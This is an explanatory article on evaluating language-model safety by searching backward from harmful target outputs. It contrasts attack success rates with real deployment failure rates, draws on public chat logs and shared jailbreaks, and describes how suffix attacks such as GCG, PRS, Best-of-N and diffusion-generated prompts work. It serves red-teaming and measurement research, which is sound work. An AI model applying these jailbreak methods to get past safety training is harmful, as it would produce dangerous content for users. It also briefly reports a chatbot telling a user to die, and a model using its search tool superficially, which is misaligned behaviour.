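# How representative are inputs found by searching backward from a harmful target output

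## What a backward search finds and what its success rate counts

Backward search tests a language model by starting from an output the model should not produce and looking for an input that produces it. In forward testing, the more familiar procedure, the tester draws inputs from some source, runs the model on them and examines the outputs. Developers use both to learn which harmful or unwanted responses a model can give. Backward searches often find an input for nearly every output the tester picks. That success rate does not measure how often users will encounter the failure, and either rate can be high while the other is low.

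Forward testing has been used to measure a harmless failure called calculator hacking, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes called its search tool superficially, as if the tool were a calculator. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled real ChatGPT conversations, so they didn't have to guess which prompts would cause the failure. A second model graded the last reply in each conversation and flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, about one in 2,800.

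A backward search starts from a target output and looks for prompts that make the model under test, called the target model, produce it. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) used the names of the 100 sitting US senators as target outputs and searched for short prompts that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would complete with each name. GPT-2 completed one of the resulting prompts, "Russia USPS chairman", with "Ed Markey", but it is hard to imagine a user typing that prompt.

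### Tokens, probabilities and judges

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt is the sequence of tokens that goes in. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Because such products get very small, people work with logarithms and add them up. The log-probability of a response o, given a prompt x, is

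log P(o | x) = Σᵢ log P(oᵢ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Many backward searches change the prompt until the target output becomes probable. Jones and colleagues note that a probability of 0.5 guarantees the output when the model always picks its most probable next token, and that much smaller values are often enough in practice.

That objective does not favor prompts that people would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary prompts such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", collected 100 responses to each, and searched for the prompt that made those responses most probable. For the soil prompt, the search returned a garbled string of word fragments with "aerate soil" in the middle. They also asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt, and its guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" They then measured how far each prompt shifted the model's responses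 away from those to the original. The garbled string scored 3.7 and GPT-4's question scored 19.4, where lower means closer.

The usual number for how odd a text looks to a model is its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text x of m tokens,

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/m) · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity would be 20. Higher perplexity means the model assigned the tokens lower probabilities on average. When Jones and colleagues wanted prompts that read less like gibberish, they added a term to their objective based on the average log probability per token, which is also what perplexity is computed from.

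A judge also has to decide whether each response is a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Later on, the word also covers whoever decides whether a prompt looks realistic. The choice of judge can greatly change the success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack found 144 successes in 150 cases. A language model that scored the replies for specific, convincing content found 4. They also read 50 replies from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

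### Two rates with different denominators

Let p(x) be the probability that an input arriving in real use is x. These probabilities together make up the deployment distribution. Let f(x) be the chance that the model gives a failing response to x. The deployment failure rate is then

R = Σₓ p(x) · f(x)

and it is the probability that an input drawn from real use gets a failing response. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the special case of a model that always picks its top token, so that f(x) is either 0 or 1. Deployed chatbots usually sample their replies, and f(x) can then lie anywhere in between.

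The chance of a harmful reply can also differ sharply between inputs that mean the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one query to Phi-4, a small open-weight model, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19 in 100 in the worst rewording. So a single phrasing poorly represents the ways people ask the same question, and the sum has to cover the phrasings they use.

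Forward testing estimates R directly: draw N inputs from the deployment distribution and divide the number of failing responses by N. This works poorly for rare failures, because the chance of seeing at least one is only 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from a public dataset. In a sample of that size, one failure corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a failure needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing. Well below that rate, as Wu and Hilton point out, the estimate is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. For a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about three billion draws, which is a large part of the reason to search backward instead.

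The figure that backward searches report is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target outputs for which the search found at least one working input. With n targets and up to k attempts at each,

ASR = (number of targets where the judge passed at least one of the k attempts) / n

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed when the figure is the fraction of attack goals achieved. The denominator of the ASR is the tester's list of targets, each counted once. The deployment failure rate is instead calculated over inputs, weighted by how often users send them, p(x), which the ASR does not take into account.

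The success rate reflects the tester's choices, beginning with the list of test items. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had classed as prohibited political requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was plainly fine in two. The search method matters as much. In tests on the senators' names, all with GPT-2 as the target model, Jones and colleagues' own method succeeded 72% of the time on average, an older method 58%, and a third never more than 5%.

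Errors by the judge distort both rates, though not equally. Suppose the true failure rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of acceptable responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate, with one response per input, as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). When α is one half, a modest FPR shifts the measured rate by a few percentage points. When α is one in 100,000, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags one acceptable response in a thousand gives a measured rate of about 101 per 100,000, roughly a hundred times the true rate.

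### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Repeated attempts make a backward search look strong, by the same arithmetic that hides rare failures from a forward test. Suppose that each candidate prompt works 10% of the time and the tester allows 25 candidates per target. All 25 fail with probability 0.9²⁵, about 0.07, so the search succeeds on about 93% of the targets. With one candidate per target, the ASR would be 10%, even though the model and the quality of the prompts are the same. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

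Some published comparisons have given methods different numbers of attempts, which distorts their attack success rates (ASRs). One study reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method on a Llama 2 chat model, against 0.31 for a rival that appends an optimized string of tokens to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rival got one response per target, while the study's own method, which left the request alone and varied only how the model samples its replies, got 392. At 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Angell and colleagues show the same effect without an attack. They put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, and its most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 sampled replies per query, 74.0% of the queries had produced at least one harmful reply.

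The 93% does rest on assumptions. The attempts have to be independent, and every target equally hard. Nguyen and colleagues warn that searches which learn from earlier attempts, or targets of mixed difficulty, will not follow the formula. Mixed difficulty can matter enormously: if the average of 10% comes from one target in ten that always gives way and nine that never do, then 25 tries still yield an ASR of 10%. A safer course is to measure the curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) does so by making n attempts per prompt, with n much larger than k, counting the c successes, and estimating the chance that k attempts contain at least one success as

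1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include a success.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of acceptable responses as successes, then over 90 independent tries per target it will report success on about 60% of the targets the model never produced.

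The 93% ASR doesn't give a deployment failure rate, R, because it leaves out the share of real traffic made up of prompts like the candidates. If each of these prompts fails 10% of the time and nothing else fails, R is that share times 0.1. For ordinary questions that account for a tenth of what users send, R is 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a hundred. For strings that turn up once in a hundred million inputs, R is 10⁻⁸ × 0.1, or one in a billion. The ASR is 93% in both cases, but a service that handles a billion inputs a day would have ten million failures daily in the first case and one in the second.

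A low ASR is no more informative about deployment than a high one. The search may simply have been weak. On three-token toxic outputs, every method that Jones and colleagues tried failed more often than it succeeded, and they could not say how many of those outputs GPT-2 would never produce from any prompt. The ASR also leaves out failures that nobody chose as targets. Few testers would have thought to target calculator hacking, an odd behavior that turned up in one GPT-5.4 reply in 2,800.

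### Three questions a search can answer

Engineers who test self-driving cars and aircraft systems encountered the same confusion earlier and have separate names for the tasks being confused. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three. The inputs in that field are disturbances, such as the movements of other vehicles, but the definitions also apply to prompts.

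Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail. The input's probability, p(x), doesn't matter. Even an input that no user would ever send counts, because it refutes the claim that the system never fails. Most backward searches on language models are falsification, and an attack success rate (ASR) measures how often falsification succeeded. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored.

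Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing input with the highest probability in real use, p(x). The search can try any input, so the inputs it tries need not be representative, but the tester must be able to estimate p(x) for each one. The result gives a lower bound on the deployment failure rate R, since R is at least p(x)·f(x) for any single input. For text, this bound is likely to be very low. People phrase the same request in thousands of ways, each of them rare, and a failure spread across all of them can add up to far more than the most likely single prompt contributes.

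Failure probability estimation measures R itself, so it needs representative inputs. The tester can draw inputs from the deployment distribution, or draw them from another distribution and correct for the difference with importance weights, which divide each input's probability in deployment by its probability under the other distribution. Without this correction, the share of a search's inputs that fail measures how often the search finds failures, not R. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) scores falsification by the proportion of all runs that ended in failure, and uses separate measures for the accuracy of the estimated probability.

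The probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when a search cannot find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. A backward search for an input that gives one particular hash would find nothing in any practical amount of time, so its ASR would be zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that hash as about one in 2²⁵⁶.

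## What real user traffic looks like and how resemblance to it is tested

Only the company that runs a chatbot can see what its users type, so everyone else has to estimate the deployment distribution from substitutes. The main ones are two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to consent to the publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the service logged 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 53% of the turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing and 7% with a coding question.

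Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a website where visitors could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Coding and software made up the largest group of topics. Two of the 20 topic clusters held many near-identical prompts built on one template, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted them in bulk.

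Real prompts are longer and messier than most test prompts. User messages average 296 tokens in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard deviation in WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean, which suggests that a minority of users paste in very long documents or code. WildChat does not count how often users paste text or make typing errors, but its examples include a question about a car that "hasnt ran since 1975" and a request to "make a ceer model paragraph".

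The share of harmful requests depends heavily on the log. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The share also depends on the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues ran a second one on WildChat, at least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Most of the flagged messages were sexual. Zhao and colleagues think that WildChat's chat service, which required no account, may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own name.

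Even on one website, the inputs varied with the model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, contained a flagged user message, compared with 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B. Users may have sought out a model that refused less, or a few heavy users may have happened to prefer it. Either way, what people sent to one model may not reliably predict what they will send to another.

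### Whose use the logs leave out

Both logs overrepresent enthusiasts. Zheng and colleagues say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying new models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes those conversations as evaluation sessions that tend to start with adversarial and explicit prompts. WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that mostly attracts people who work with computers.

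Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared an expanded release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. The later months of the expanded WildChat also contain huge numbers of identical templates for jobs such as translation, which look automated, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onward.

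The closest thing to a representative picture of user traffic is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a representative sample of consumer conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Programming had a relatively small share, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the size of the analysis as 1.5 million conversations. The study gives outsiders categories, but to check whether a particular prompt looks real, a tester needs text to compare it with.

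Newer collections get closer to everyday accounts, each with its own bias:

- Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from links that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. People probably share the conversations they find impressive or funny.
- *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the full histories of 300 ChatGPT users, about 138,000 conversations. To take part, a user needed at least 100 conversations, which excludes anyone who only tried the product.
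- *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, covers 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The contributors were people who do paid online tasks and agreed to sell their histories.

All of these records come from chat windows. They leave out most of what companies' own software sends to a model, as well as agent traffic, where much of the input is files, web pages and the results of earlier actions. They also leave out conversations that users would never agree to publish. There may be no useful public log to compare against for a failure that mainly affects coding agents or people in distress.

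### The jailbreaks people really try

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites, and in open datasets, up to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts.

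This collection counts each prompt once, however many people used it, but the WildChat log gives some idea of how often jailbreak prompts are reused. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in the log were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and that the seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. The most common appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, who each sent it about 18 times on average. "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times and came from 531 users. It was also much less effective. A toxicity classifier flagged the replies to 16% of its uses, compared with 62% for the most common prompt.

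People also write their own attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took flagged single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept about 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, such as adding a content warning or passing the request off as humor. It found 5,688 distinct tactics overall and an average of 6.3 per prompt, compared with 4.6 for prompts from PAIR, an automated method in which a language model keeps rewriting an attack. Because the paper left out attempts that failed on the lightly trained model, it provides a good catalogue of tactics but can't show how common each one is among all attempts.

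Real users' jailbreak attempts are worded much like ordinary chat. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations and compared a sample of jailbreaks with ordinary chat on measures including vocabulary, compressibility and how predictable the text was to a language model. Nearly all the differences were negligible, though successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer and more repetitive. However, Creo and colleagues counted any conversation with toxic user text as a jailbreak attempt, so a plain request for an explicit story qualifies even if it contains no trick.

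No one seems to have published a search of these logs for machine-optimized suffixes, the strings of odd tokens that some backward searches attach to a request, so how often they occur in real traffic is unknown. An average over 100,000 conversations, as in the comparison by Creo and colleagues, would not reveal a few dozen of them. Indirect evidence suggests they are rare. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, argues that real attackers mostly use simple techniques. It cites a study of 100 suspicious samples in which attackers had cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched logos, so this evidence comes from image classifiers, not chatbots. LMSYS-Chat-1M would be a poor place to look for suffixes because it ends in August 2023, a month after the best-known suffix method came out. The expanded WildChat would be a fairer test because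 it runs to July 2025.

### Three populations of users

Deployment traffic can be divided into three groups by what users are trying to do. Benign users want ordinary help and run into a failure by accident. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an academic conversation about elder care in which a chatbot suddenly told the user to die. Casual rule-breakers ask outright for something the model should refuse, or paste in a prompt they found to get it. Determined attackers keep changing their prompts until one works.

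If w is the share of inputs that each group sends, then

p(x) = w_benign · p_benign(x) + w_casual · p_casual(x) + w_determined · p_determined(x)

and the deployment failure rate R is the same weighted sum of the three groups' failure rates. Suppose that benign users send 95% of inputs and get a failure once in 100,000, that casual rule-breakers send 4.99% and succeed once in 100, and that determined attackers send the remaining 0.01% and succeed half the time. Then R is about 56 in 100,000, and casual rule-breakers account for roughly nine-tenths of it. Determined attackers contribute about 5 in 100,000, although R counts an explicit story and working instructions for a weapon as one failure each, so it understates how much they matter.

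The true shares are hard to measure because logs record text, not intentions, which is why Creo and colleagues classified conversations by outcome. Still, the evidence on shared jailbreaks fits the division between casual and determined users. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each.

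Past logs also represent the determined group worst, because its inputs change whenever the model does. Shen and colleagues tested their prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 and found that about 71% of them now worked less than 10% of the time. They then changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. An attacker who rewords prompts this way is doing a kind of backward search by hand. A search algorithm may therefore be a reasonable model of what these attackers send, though it is a very poor model of what benign users send.

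### Testing likelihood under a model trained on logs

Whether a prompt found by search resembles real traffic depends on which log the tester uses to represent that traffic. A "Do Anything Now" prompt is typical of a jailbreak forum but very unusual among homework questions. After choosing a log, the tester can compare the prompt with it in four common ways.

One test is to train a language model on logged user messages and compute the probability it assigns to the searched prompt. Testers usually report perplexity, which averages over tokens, because the total probability shrinks so fast with length. At a perplexity of 6.4, a 70-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶ and a 296-token prompt about 10⁻²³⁹, though each length is average for one of the logs. Some systems also block prompts above a perplexity threshold.

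Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a separate model on each of seven conversation datasets and tested each model on unseen user messages from all seven. The models also received a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. The model trained on WildChat had a perplexity of 6.41 on new WildChat messages and 8.38 on messages from ShareChat, so messages from real users of other chatbots were harder for it to predict. Its perplexity was 5.39 on messages from crowdworkers whom Anthropic had recruited to produce training data, so by this test their messages resemble WildChat more than new WildChat messages do.

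This is probably because crowdworkers write short, formulaic messages, and predictable text has low perplexity. A perplexity test can therefore pass a bland but unrepresentative prompt and reject a real one that contains code, rare names or an unusual language. Suh and Chang removed duplicates and boilerplate prompts from the log before training, which makes sense for their purpose, but a model trained on a log cleaned this way may assign too low a probability to jailbreaks that hundreds of people copy and paste.

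### Testing with a classifier

Another approach is to mix equal numbers of searched and logged prompts, train a classifier to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on prompts it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% means that it can only guess. More generally, if the accuracy is a, then

2a − 1 = (share of logged prompts it labels "logged") − (share of searched prompts it labels "logged")

At 80% accuracy, for instance, there is a recognizable set of prompts whose share of the log is 60 percentage points larger than its share of the search results.

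Classifiers can also tell two sets of real traffic apart. Suh and Chang trained one to separate WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M using only the users' side of each conversation, and it was right 78.7% of the time. When they selected conversations so that the two sets matched in topic, task, length and type of follow-up, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. If a classifier separates searched prompts from a log with 79% accuracy, then by this measure the prompts differ from the log about as much as one website's users differ from another's. It would be sensible to report such a baseline next to the result, since even genuine prompts from another source can be distinguished with more than 50% accuracy.

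A classifier can also rely on traces of how someone prepared the data. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 28% of conversations contain placeholders that replaced people's names. Suh and Chang deleted such markers, and when they put them back in a three-way comparison, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. An ordinary prompt containing a real name could therefore fail a resemblance test because it lacks a placeholder.

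A weak classifier can miss unrepresentative prompts. In the same three-way comparison, training on 1,200 conversations instead of 120,000 reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 65.3%, and many backward searches produce only a few hundred prompts to train on. Even with a good classifier, a high score means only that a prompt is more typical of the log than of the search results. This is useful for computing importance weights, but the prompt may still be rare in both.

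### Testing distance to the nearest logged prompt

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester embeds the searched prompt and every logged prompt, then finds the logged prompt closest to the searched one. A small distance between the two shows that at least one user sent something on roughly the same subject, but not how many users did.

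Closeness to real prompts in embedding space is a lenient test of resemblance. Zhao and colleagues embedded 10,000 opening prompts from each of several datasets and plotted them in two dimensions. The real user prompts in WildChat overlapped almost perfectly with those in the other datasets, including the prompts a language model wrote for Alpaca. A two-dimensional plot hides many differences, but this result suggests that machine-written prompts can easily land near real ones.

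Closeness in meaning is also a poor predictor of whether the model will fail, as the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues showed. A search could find the wording of a request that fails most often, and the logged input closest to it in meaning might be a version that almost never fails.

Real prompts fail a resemblance test when the log used for comparison contains nothing like them. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, shows a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A real Midjourney request could look isolated if it were compared only with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Adding prompts to a log can shorten the distance to the nearest one but never lengthen it, so distances computed against logs of different sizes are not comparable.

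### Asking a person or a model

The last test is to show the prompt to a judge and ask whether a user might have written it. This measures plausibility, and the answer depends on the judge's idea of what users write. GPT-4's question about garden soil, from the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, would surely pass, but a judge can't tell whether one user in a thousand asks it or one in a billion. The request for a "ceer model paragraph" might well fail, even though it came from a real user.

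Judges may also miss real differences. Suh and Chang cite earlier work on images in which classifiers could tell which dataset a picture came from, although human experts found the differences much less apparent. Giving judges real examples for comparison should help if the examples are typical. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses 1,000 real dialogues to evaluate simulated users, and it selected dialogues in which the user took at least four turns to complete a single coherent task. That suits a study of long conversations, but about 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, so a judge who learned what users are like from the selected dialogues could find much real traffic strange.

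## Optimized suffixes: searching against one model

A suffix search takes a harmful request, leaves its wording alone and adds a short string of tokens after it. The search changes those extra tokens until the target model is likely to begin its reply with a string the tester has fixed in advance, usually one that starts "Sure, here is". If r is the request, s the suffix and t the target string, the search looks for the s that maximizes

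log P(t | r, s)

The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, a prompt has 640,000 possible single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG therefore uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each swap would change the target's log-probability. It lists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, picks 512 single swaps at random from those lists, runs the model on the resulting prompts and keeps the one that makes the target most probable. The next round starts from that prompt. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, so each search scored 256,000 prompts.

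"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tests GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark it introduced with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. For the strings, which average 16 tokens, a search succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. For the instructions, it succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. On the first 100 strings, GCG succeeded 88 times against Vicuna-7B and 57 times against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the best older method succeeded 25 and 3 times. A single suffix optimized on 25 instructions at once also worked on 98% of 100 new instructions for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2.

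GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but random search needs only the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, which some companies' interfaces provide. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined random search with a long handwritten prompt that sets rules for the reply. The search starts with a suffix of 25 tokens. Each step changes a few adjacent tokens at a random position and keeps the change only if "Sure" becomes more probable as the first token of the reply. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps. For a difficult request, it can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

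Later papers call the combination PRS. With GPT-4 as judge, it had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on 50 AdvBench requests against models including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the handwritten prompt reached 100% without a suffix, so a high ASR for PRS may be due more to the handwritten prompt than to the search. Researchers now use GCG and PRS mainly as baselines for newer methods.

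### Why the search leaves natural text

The objective contains no term for how probable the suffix is as text. Two suffixes that make the target equally likely get the same score, even if one is an English sentence and the other is a string nobody has ever typed. Jones and colleagues had added such a term to their search, but the original versions of GCG and PRS have none.

Where the search ends up then depends largely on how many strings are unnatural. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, or roughly 20 plausible choices per token, then roughly 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, of those strings are natural, which is one in 10⁶⁴.

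Natural strings may well be more likely to produce the target, since they can include a request for it. But even if one natural string in 10¹⁰ worked, and only one unnatural string in 10³⁰, there would be 10¹⁶ natural solutions and 10⁶⁰ unnatural ones. Starting the search from an English sentence does not keep the string natural for long, because few of the 32,000 tokens fit at any given position and the search does not penalize swaps that ruin the sentence.

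Measured perplexities support this. *DiffusionAttacker* (2024) reports average perplexities of about 1,400 to 1,700 for GCG's prompts on three models, compared with about 45 for prompts from AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write the suffixes. A thirtyfold difference in perplexity makes a 20-token string more than 10²⁹ times less probable.

The suffixes can contain some meaningful text, though. Zou and colleagues started a search from an arbitrary string and noticed that part of the resulting suffix read like an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure", which was close to what the objective rewarded. They also had the impression that suffixes optimized over several requests and models had more recognizable structure.

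How natural the suffixes look also depends on the target model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text. PRS suffixes for Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in that text, while those for Llama-3.1-8B used pairs more like those in ordinary writing. This is a weak kind of naturalness, since a string of familiar pairs can still be meaningless.

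Improbable text can also become common once someone publishes it. Anyone can paste a suffix that works on most requests, as WildChat users did with jailbreaks they found online. How often the suffix appears in deployment then depends on how widely it circulates, which no language model can predict from its text.

### Model-specific and data-specific prompts

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data-specific and model-specific prompts that elicit harmful responses. A data-specific prompt is likely to lead to a harmful response under the distribution of natural language that models learn from. Such a prompt should work on many models, since they train on much of the same text. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to harm under that distribution but likely to do so in one model, so it should usually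 fail on others.

Let q(x) be the probability of prompt x in natural text. The quantity behind the definition is the probability of the prompt given that the response is harmful. By Bayes' rule it is

q̃(x) = q(x) · Pr(harmful response | x) / Pr(harmful response)

This is high only for prompts that people write and that harmful responses tend to follow. If q were the deployment distribution, q̃(x) would be the share of deployment failures that come from prompt x, or p(x)·f(x)/R in the earlier notation. But q describes training text, and what people publish on the web can differ a great deal from what they type to a chatbot.

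Hu and colleagues tested the distinction by trying prompts made for Llama3-8B on five other models: Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B, Zephyr-7B and two versions of Llama3-8B with extra training against attacks. Some prompts came from GCG and some from Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles words and changes capitals and characters until a version of the request works. Others came from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given harmful reply. The diffusion prompts transferred much better than the others.

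*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar test on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the ASR for prompts made with Llama3-8B as the source model and, for comparison, the ASR when GCG searched against the tested model itself. Best-of-N and the diffusion method do not optimize against any model.

| Tested model | GCG, searching directly | GCG, transferred | Best-of-N | Diffusion |
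|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 97% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B with latent adversarial training | 20% | 0% | 6% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B with circuit breakers | 8% | 7% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B with MixAT | 1% | 0% | 2% | 88% |

Suffixes that GCG optimizes against one model can still work fairly often on another. Among the ordinary models, GCG lost only a quarter of its successes on Qwen2.5-7B when the suffixes came from Llama3-8B, but more than two-thirds on Phi-4-mini. The three hardened versions of Llama3-8B are poor evidence that the suffixes are model-specific, because GCG mostly fails on them even when it searches against them directly.

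The number of attempts also affects the comparison, since the diffusion method had 2,000 prompts per request and needed only one to work. In a test on ChatGPT-5, Lüdke and colleagues gave each method 100 prompts per request. The diffusion prompts reached an ASR of 53%, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG suffixes from a Llama model, so extra attempts alone don't explain the diffusion method's lead. But if all requests were equally hard, a success rate of only about 0.75% per prompt would produce an ASR of 53% over 100 attempts.

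Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence that the two kinds of weakness differ when they trained two copies of Llama3-8B. They trained the first to withstand small changes to the numbers that represent its input tokens. GCG's ASR fell from 39% to 4% and Best-of-N's from 99% to zero, but the diffusion method's fell only from 98% to 88%. When they trained the second copy only on diffusion prompts, the diffusion method's ASR fell to 23%, but Best-of-N's was still 88%. So a developer who fixes the failures found by suffix searches may leave most failures on more natural prompts unfixed.

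### What transfer can show about representativeness

Hu and colleagues classify Best-of-N as model-specific, but Lüdke and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it changes the request at random without using any information about the target model. It succeeded on every request for both ordinary models in the table. But its prompts are full of scrambled words and stray capitals, and few users write that way. So a method can work across models even if its prompts are very rare in deployment.

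This follows from the formula for q̃(x), which multiplies the probability that someone writes the prompt by the probability of harm once they have. A transfer test sends the same prompt to several models, so it gives evidence only about the probability of harm. Diffusion prompts may also be closer to natural text, but showing this requires separate evidence, such as a comparison with logged prompts.

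Failure to transfer to other models also doesn't show that a prompt is rare. Calculator hacking occurred in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and it would be just as common there if no other company's model did it. A company estimating its own model's failure rate therefore doesn't need to know whether a competitor's model would fail on the same input.

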